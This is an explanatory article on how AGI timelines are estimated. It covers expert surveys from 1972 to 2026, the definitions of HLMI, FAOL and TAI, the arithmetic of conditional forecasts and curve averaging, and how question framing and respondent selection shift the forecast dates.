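# How AGI timelines are estimated from surveys, published forecasts and trends

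## What an AGI timeline estimate is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such a system will exist. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories consult these estimates because how they prepare for AGI depends on whether it is five years away or fifty.

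A full AGI timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, with some probability left for its never arriving. News reports tend to give a single date instead. Forecasters usually add up the probabilities from the earliest year onward to get a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that AGI will have arrived by each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off at the chance the forecaster gives to AGI ever arriving. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the surveys' results on timing usually appear as a cumulative curve.

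### Reading the 10%, 50% and 90% years

Few people could draw such a curve unaided, so survey researchers ask for a few points on it. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts about a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. By what year did they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that one would exist? Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The middle answers were these:

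| Chance of arrival | By the year | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | One chance in ten by 2022; nine in ten that it comes later or never |
| 50% | 2040 | Even odds between arrival by 2040 and a later arrival or none |
| 90% | 2075 | Nine chances in ten by 2075; one in ten that it comes later or never |

The 50% year is the median, and "the median is 2040" is a much weaker claim than "AGI will arrive in 2040". A forecaster who accepts this table gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving between 2022 and 2040 and another 40% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2075. If those chances are spread evenly over the years, they come to about 2% a year before 2040 and about 1% a year after it, so the chance that AGI arrives in 2040 itself is only 1% or 2%.

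It follows that nobody can refute a median by waiting for the date to pass. If 2041 opens without AGI, something has happened to which the forecaster gave even odds. What the passing of time does do is move the estimate. Suppose that no machine met the definition by 2022. The forecaster then drops the ten points that lay on the years up to 2022 and rescales the remaining ninety. The chance of arrival by 2040 falls from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%, and the median slips to roughly 2044 if the later points are spread evenly. This happens without any discovery about AI, good or bad. (Real forecasters have had plenty of other news since 2012, much of it pointing the other way.)

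"Median" has two meanings in these estimates. Within one person's forecast, it is the year with a 50% chance, and across a group, it is the middle answer. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median in both senses, since half the respondents put their own 50% year earlier and half put it later. The mean of the same answers was 2081, so the estimate depends on how researchers combine them. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers pulled the mean four decades later without moving the median.

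### What is supposed to arrive

A date is of little use until one knows which event it belongs to. Four terms recur in this literature.

| Term | The event | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks; each study sets its own threshold | Ability |
| HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability, task by task |
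| FAOL (full automation of labor) | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability, job by job |
| TAI (transformative AI) | AI changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution | Effect on the world |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording of HLMI and FAOL, which comes from the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents are to ignore any aspect of a task or job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Müller and Bostrom had earlier used the name HLMI for a much lower bar, which covers most professions instead of every task and compares the machine with a typical human instead of any human worker. Their 2040 date and a later HLMI date from AI Impacts therefore refer to different levels of machine capability.

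*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" (TAI) to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn the definition into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Unlike AGI, TAI does not have to be general, so a set of narrower systems would qualify if their combined effect were large enough.

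Thresholds for AGI vary a good deal. The RAND definition, from Sarma and colleagues, is systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, set a stricter test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In every mainly non-physical occupation, its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor. A forecaster could therefore, without contradiction, expect AGI years earlier under the RAND definition than under the institute's.

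The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows most clearly how much a timeline estimate depends on the event being forecast. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, and FAOL should arrive with HLMI or very soon after. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. The gap is only ten years at the 10% level, which the forecasts reach in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

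The gap between answers to the two questions has persisted. In the newest survey, which AI Impacts put to researchers in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the 50% years are 2042 for one question and 2098 for the other, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The claim that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people "by 2042" therefore reflects only one of the two questions.

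### Capability, deployment and social effect

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI may still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely in products and daily work; and when it begins to alter productivity, labor markets or international politics on a large scale.

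A technology's economic effects can come long after the technology itself. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that AI will have the same lags as older technologies, and they add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own adoption. Still, separating AGI's arrival from its economic effects can resolve some apparent disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

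HLMI and FAOL are both about capability. The survey questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once machines could do it, even if every employer still hires people. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the wording of the question rules that out. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read it the same way, and this could partly explain why the FAOL dates are so late.

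The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI falls between capability and deployment, because it requires the system to be commercially available, which excludes one that a laboratory keeps to itself. TAI is defined by its effects on society. It could arrive well after AGI if companies and governments are slow to adopt the technology, or before AGI if narrower systems prove transformative by themselves.

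### Conditional forecasts

Some forecasts are conditional, and people often leave out the condition when they repeat them. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave it an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

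The figure of 2050 therefore describes only those futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get a statement about all futures, one multiplies:

chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it comes before 2100 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

On these numbers, the unconditional chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance of no such agreement before 2100. The unconditional median is the year when the unconditional chance reaches 50%, which happens when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the published points puts that at about 2057, seven years later than the date in the institute's own heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

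This arithmetic is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions. The result may differ from what the institute would have found by multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median. The event is also a little unusual because the panelists are estimating when a majority of them will agree that a system meets the definition. That agreement could come after the first such system, or before it if the panelists are too enthusiastic.

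Other conditions are easier to miss. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The HLMI question in the AI Impacts surveys includes the same condition, but the FAOL question does not. An HLMI estimate such as 2047 is therefore a forecast for a world without a devastating war or a comparable setback to research. Readers cannot convert it as above, because the surveys had no question about how likely such a disruption is.

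Leaving out answers has a similar effect. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of a year and excluded those replies from the averages. This hardly affects the 50% year, for which only seven people ticked "never", but 28 people (16.5%) ticked it for the 90% year. The 2075 in the table above therefore reflects only respondents who thought the chance would reach 90% at some point. Counting "never" as later than any year can only move that figure later.

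### The material, and how to check it

Researchers estimate AGI timelines from three kinds of material. Surveys record what AI researchers and other experts expect at the time they are asked. Earlier published forecasts, collected in catalogues and reviews, show what people predicted and why, and some of the predicted dates have already passed. Forecasters also take measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train AI models or in the length of tasks the models can complete, and extend them to a level they assume represents AGI.

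Much of this work is grey literature, meaning reports, blog posts and forum posts published outside peer-reviewed journals. Sarma and colleagues found that most forecasting research appears on discussion forums, prediction platforms and the blogs of research organisations, and they count some of these pieces among the most influential in the field. Claims in this literature are harder to check because often no referee has reviewed the argument before publication, searches of journal databases miss much of it, and authors can revise a page after others have quoted it.

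AI Impacts first reported that its 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2059. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the same survey, and attribute the change in a footnote to small code changes and better data cleaning. Portfolio still printed 2059 in October 2026. The one-year difference is trivial, but a reader who sees both numbers can't tell a correction from a mistake without checking the source. Reading the question that respondents saw also corrects larger errors, such as reading the full automation of labor (FAOL) estimate as a forecast of deployment.

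Grey literature can be as easy to verify as a journal article. AI Impacts publishes the anonymised answers to its survey, so anyone with the skill can refit the curves and check whether they get the same years. Grey literature also comes out much sooner. Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023 and released the results as a preprint in January 2024. The journal version followed in October 2025, ten months after researchers had completed the next round of the survey.

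## Expert surveys and what they have found

Researchers have surveyed experts about the arrival of human-level AI since 1972. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue last updated in January 2024, lists 20 such surveys. Each survey reduces the guesses of a group, which might be ten people or several thousand, to one or a few dates. Most of the steps in that process can move the dates by years.

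### From a list of names to a median year

Survey teams usually contact everyone who has recently published at certain academic venues. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, it widened the pool to six venues.

Other teams have asked people connected with a particular conference or society, and the choice can affect the result. The people whom Müller and Bostrom reached through two conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040. Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048, and both the Greek association of AI researchers and a list of the 100 most cited AI authors gave 2050. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which helped to pull the combined median down to 2040. (The AI Impacts catalogue gives 2040 for the most cited authors too, but that is the figure for the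 whole sample.)

People who work on AGI probably know the most about the problem, but AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect their forecasts to be optimistic. Someone who thought AGI was far off would be less likely to work on it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Next the team sends invitations and reminders, and people seem more likely to reply if they know the sender. Müller and Bostrom got replies from 65% of the people at the AGI conferences, which they had hosted or organised, and from 10% of the Greek association, where they assumed most members had never heard of them.

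Response rates also depend on who counts as invited. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports that 40% of the people invited completed the survey, about twice the usual rate for surveys of conference authors. However, the researchers had picked attendees at random at three conferences in the summer of 2018 and sent the link only to those who agreed to take part, so the 40% excludes everyone who had already declined.

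Some survey replies contain no usable forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that invited 2,652 conference authors and received 524 responses, or 20%. Of these, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time, and two entered text instead of a number. That left 296 forecasts, from 11% of the people invited.

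The questionnaire also has to define the event, preferably without loaded words. Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought such terms would associate the survey with a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead and defined it by what the machine can do, though one expert still objected that they could not say what a "typical human" was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used no label and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

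Survey teams usually ask for probabilities in one of two ways. One is to fix the years and ask for the chance that AGI will exist within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. The other is to fix the probabilities and ask in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Fixed probabilities tend to produce earlier dates, so in 2016 AI Impacts gave each form to half of its respondents.

The economist Robin Hanson asked about past progress instead of future dates. He informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come toward human level in the past 20 years, and nearly all put it below 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. AI Impacts put similar questions to its 2016 respondents and did not, at a glance, find timelines that long, though it adds that nobody had analysed those answers carefully.

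### Fitting a curve to three answers

Three answers give three points, and the team needs a whole curve. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a standard description of waiting times with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability density t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

With k = 1 this is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival in the coming year stays the same until the event happens. A larger k makes very early arrival less likely and gives the cumulative curve an S shape.

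A computer searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's answers. If F(t) is the curve's cumulative probability at year t, and the answers pair the years t₁, t₂ and t₃ with the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it minimises

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 19 years closely matches these answers, giving 10%, 28% and 62%. The curve reaches 50% at about 32 years, which serves as the respondent's median even though they didn't state one.

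The gamma curve always climbs toward 100%, so it can't represent the view of a respondent who sees a 30% chance that human-level AI never arrives. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of curve, suspect that this partly explains why their combined forecast rises so steeply, and they ask readers to keep it in mind when looking at dates far in the future.

### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts combines the curves by taking the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each year. The median year of the combined curve can be very different from the mean of the respondents' median years.

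Take two respondents with exponential curves. One has a median of 10 years and the other a median of 100 years. The chances they give to arrival within t years are

early respondent: 1 − 2^(−t/10)

late respondent: 1 − 2^(−t/100)

| Years from now | Early respondent | Late respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

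The averaged curve reaches 50% at about 26 years, when the two probabilities add up to 100%. At 55 years, the mean of the two medians, the averaged curve is already at 65%.

The two results differ because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a median can be any number of years. By year 26, the early respondent gives an 83.5% probability that the machine exists, so the late respondent has to give only 16.5% for the average to reach 50%. The mean of the medians, by contrast, includes the late respondent's full 100 years. If that median moved from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the medians would jump from 55 to 505 years, while the 50% point of the averaged curve would move only from 26 to about 49. If the late respondent were certain that the machine would never exist, there would be no second median to average, and the averaged curve would approach 50% without reaching it.

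Averaging also produces a very wide forecast. In the example, the combined chance reaches 10% after about three years but 90% only after 232, because the respondent with the late forecast alone determines the far end of the curve. This helps explain some odd-looking dates in the AI Impacts surveys, where the 90% year was 2288 in the 2022 round and 2186 in 2023.

Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the respondents' k values and, separately, the median of their θ values, and drew one gamma curve from the pair. They cite evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate, and it also reduces the influence of extreme answers. With two respondents the median is the midpoint, so their method would give 55 years in the example. With 289 respondents, it gave nearly the same 50% year as averaging probabilities, but a steeper curve. For the 2016 AI Impacts answers, their method gave 2058,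 while AI Impacts had published 2061.

### The main surveys from 1972 to 2023

The dates in this table refer to quite different events, so the event column matters as much as the year column.

| Fielded | Run by | Replies | Response rate | Event | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | Not known | Intelligence at adult human level | 2022 (middle answer) |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 | Not known | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
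| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, at the level of a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 | 40% | 99% of paid tasks, by one broadly capable system | 2074 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 (296 usable) | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
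| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI, as in 2016 | 2047 |

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results from his graph as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. On that reading, 29% of respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years, by 1992, while 31% chose fifty years and 40% chose longer. AI Impacts gives similar proportions and notes that the poll conflicts with the common belief that early AI forecasters were wildly optimistic.

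Surveys became frequent only after 2005. A 2006 conference marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name. Its organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen.

Three years later, Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. The group gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Three years of progress is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the surveys. The people at the two meetings had very different views of the field to begin with.

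Müller and Bostrom also drew many of their respondents from AGI conferences and asked about a fairly undemanding level of machine intelligence. In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed ordinary machine learning researchers instead, using a much more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. The resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods.

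In the surveys before 2016 that asked for probabilities, the median year always fell between 2035 and 2050. The 2016 survey used a new kind of respondent and a harder target, so its later dates don't show that experts had become more cautious. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents can matter. The median was 2061 among his 200 AI experts, 2065 among his 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 readers of an article about a poker-playing program.

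Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several levels of AI capability and found that the forecast dates varied widely with the level. The median respondent in 2018 thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI systems working collectively, each perhaps good at only one kind of task, would be able to do half of all paid tasks by about 2030, 90% by 2043 and 99% by 2068. For a single broadly capable system, the years were 2051 for 90% of tasks and 2074 for 99%. The AI Impacts catalogue lists only the 2074 figure, the latest of the five.

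Those forecasts also leave out some of the most sceptical answers. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave a date more than 5,000 years away for at least one of the targets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted these answers as "never" and discarded them because they could not fit a curve to them.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues asked about an event almost identical to one of these, when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their 50% year was 2060, 17 years later than the 2043 found by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Part of the gap is probably due to the form of the question, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues fixed the probabilities for all their respondents and Zhang and colleagues did so for only some. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recruited 45 people at a conference on human-level AI, who gave earlier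 dates than the rest, and this may explain another part.

Zhang and colleagues also put the HLMI question again to the 352 people who had answered it for AI Impacts in 2016. As far as they knew, no earlier team had gone back to the same respondents. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Still, following the same people removes one source of doubt about every other comparison in the table, which is that each survey reached different people.

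Forecasts for nearer milestones moved earlier between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 that date was 2034, possibly because language models had improved so much in between. The forecast for human-level AI hardly changed.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions between June and August 2022, and its results were similarly stable. The 50% year for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The date for the full automation of labor (FAOL) moved later, from about 2136 (roughly 120 years after the 2016 survey) to 2164.

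AI Impacts asked the same questions again in October 2023, about fourteen months later. The 50% year for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds, is the obvious candidate for the cause, although the survey can't establish that. The pool of respondents had also changed, because the survey drew on six publication venues instead of two.

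| AI Impacts round | 10% year for HLMI | 50% year for HLMI | Years from survey to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

The last column matters because a forecast date gets a year closer every year even if it never changes. This accounts for nearly all of the shortening in timelines between 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, nearly all of it came from experts forecasting earlier dates.

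### The fourth AI Impacts survey

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' write-up of the December 2024 survey round, describes advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies (10%), and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

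The HLMI median is 2042, which was 18 years away when the researchers answered. That is five years earlier than in the 2023 round, a smaller shift than the previous one, which also moved the median earlier. The FAOL median moved 18 years earlier, to 2098.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because AI Impacts draws its names from academic venues, where these companies have published less and less in recent years. The median expert in other surveys expects much less progress than the heads of these companies do, so a sample with more company researchers might well give earlier dates, though it is unclear how much earlier.

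The response rate has also fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. But AI Impacts contacted far more people in 2024, and more than four times as many responded as in 2016.

### Old answers, new headlines

These answers appeared in September 2026, about 21 months after they were collected. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a discussion forum, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, for something newer than the 2023 round, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues therefore describe the median of 2047 as the most recent from a large expert survey as of early 2026, when it was more than two years old and AI Impacts had held newer answers for over a year.

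Surveys outside AI Impacts can have the same delay. Zhang and colleagues collected most of their answers in September and October 2019 and released the paper in June 2022. In March 2020, they sent out a corrected questionnaire because a technical error had dropped some questions.

A lag this long matters more now than it would have between 2016 and 2022, when opinion was steady. The HLMI median moved thirteen years earlier between the second and third rounds and another five between the third and fourth, with only about fourteen months between rounds each time. If researchers kept revising at the slower of those rates after December 2024, their median would have reached the mid-2030s by the time the figure of 2042 was published. They may just as well have stopped revising. Newspapers reported the survey as news in the autumn of 2026, but it describes what researchers thought at the end of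 2024.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has built a survey that avoids much of this delay. Its report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of a standing panel, known as LEAP, which includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. Respondents explain the reasons for their numerical forecasts. Because the institute surveys the same panel each time, a change in the results is more likely to reflect a real change of opinion than if each round reached new people.

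In the panel's April and May 2026 round, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047 on the same assumption. The institute published the results in June.

Respondents gave much earlier dates when asked about a nearer milestone. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

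| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks at 80% success | Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The best model had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so all three groups expected that figure to at least double by the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, toward the end of the survey period, so panelists who had already answered could not take it into account.

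The experts thus expect AGI two decades after a model can reliably do a day's work in software. The two dates are compatible because the institute's strict definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, not just programming, and includes conditions on price and availability that a benchmark does not.

Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts across the panel's questions. For example, experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

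Some of LEAP's questions are easy to misreport. In one, panelists read several scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one, and estimated what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match when the time came. The institute at first presented the results as if they were probabilities. After a critic known as titotal objected, it changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI in 2030 most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

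The 23% is the share of the panel expected to pick the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would pick that scenario and the rest would pick a slower one. That expert would answer "23%" while giving no chance to a majority verdict for rapid progress.

### A newer poll, with a lower bar

The most recent survey of researchers is much smaller. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years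 and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it could not be built.

Adding up the shares puts the median answer three to five years away, between 2029 and 2031. That is more than ten years earlier than the AI Impacts median and about twenty years earlier than LEAP's. The time elapsed since December 2024 can't explain the difference from LEAP, which surveyed its experts only five months earlier. The Cybernews definition requires a wide range of tasks, while the AI Impacts definition requires all of them. Respondents also picked a time bracket and gave no probabilities, so their confidence is unknown.

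Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports the poll, and notes that more than half of the researchers believe AGI will require a technological breakthrough. Playtech puts the share at 52.4%, with another 19.4% who consider current methods sufficient and 26.2% who think they might be.

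## How far expert surveys can be trusted

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers has to come from the question. Researchers call this a framing effect, and in these surveys it can shift the forecast date by decades.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In the 2023 survey, 875 people estimated the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach set probabilities, and 837 estimated its probability by set years. Grace and colleagues report that the first group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 (2057). The published year of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

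The effect already appeared in the first round. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 40 years. People asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years should then have said about 50%, but their median was 30%.

Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019. They report that giving respondents fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter, but their estimate is a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, timelines were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They also warn that none of the significant results in that analysis would remain significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested.

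Answers to short-term questions about particular tasks seem less sensitive to the form of the question. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two forms for ten of the survey's narrower milestones. Asking about fixed years gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

Nobody has established why the effect occurs, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question for future research. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will, while asking for the chance within the next ten years lets a doubtful respondent give a number close to zero. Both groups answered using the same definition of HLMI, so a difference in what they thought it meant can't explain the gap.

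### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor (FAOL) is much larger, at 69 years in the 2023 survey. The pattern is odd, as the median answers from 2016 show.

| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 40 | 10% |
| Machines can do the job of an AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Machines can do a job that the respondent expects to be among the last | 100 | 0% |
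| FAOL (every occupation) | 90 | 0.01% |

If jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can't come before full automation of labor (FAOL). Yet respondents expect HLMI 50 years before FAOL, and even before the automation of their own profession.

One reading is that many researchers have no consistent picture of the future and make up an answer to whatever question they get. The effect of asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities supports this. So do the last two rows of the table, where the median date for FAOL, which covers all jobs, is ten years earlier than the median date for one of those jobs. That could not happen if the same people had answered both questions consistently. The FAOL date has also changed more between rounds than the HLMI date.

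The other reading is that respondents understood the two questions differently and gave a sensible answer to each. A former AI Impacts employee goes through several versions of this idea in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*:

- Respondents might expect a major disruption to science, which only the HLMI question rules out, but the essay doubts that most of them read the wording so closely.
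- If respondents had adoption in mind for FAOL, despite the instructions, they were predicting half a century or more in which companies keep hiring people for work that machines do better and more cheaply.
- "Task" may suggest something narrow and well specified, or something purely mental. Many jobs also involve physical work and vague responsibilities.
- The examples differ. Before the HLMI question, people saw four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry. Before the FAOL question, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to go.

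The essay tentatively attributes the gap to what people imagine a task to be. That seems right for at least part of the gap. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and then searched for the hardest job is likely to set a higher standard than someone who has just thought about laundry. But a shared misunderstanding and a shared bias could both contribute. Either would persist across survey rounds, so the gap's consistent direction doesn't decide between them.

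The essay suggests that AI Impacts ask some people both questions to see whether they still give different dates. It also suggests checking whether respondents who happened to get easier example tasks gave earlier dates for HLMI. If they did, that would show that the examples shape what people take "every task" to mean.

The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) also depends partly on curve-fitting. Respondents who were asked about fixed years gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead, and in 2016 their median probability of FAOL by then was 3%. The year in which such a forecast reaches 50% depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The essay's writer is comfortable reading "2116" as "maybe never", and is unsure whether the typical researcher thinks AGI is achievable in the foreseeable future.

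### Who answers

The choice of whom to invite to a survey can affect its results as much as the framing of its questions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts public predictions made since 2000 by the speaker's occupation. The median predicted year was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, while the least optimistic differed by around 60. The median was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for people outside all three groups.

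These figures come from voluntary public predictions, not a survey. The predictions span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts had to infer from each statement when its author thought human-level AI would become more likely than not. People who volunteer predictions may also differ from those who answer questionnaires. In a separate comparison of similar groups, AI Impacts found that median predictions were about a decade later in surveys than in voluntary statements.

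People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and that alone could produce such a gap, even if scientists' guesses were spread evenly around the right date.

The choice of respondents was a serious weakness of the early surveys. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2016 that most of these surveys had respondents who were mainly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by an objective rule. The one exception it found was Müller and Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited authors, only 29 of whom replied.

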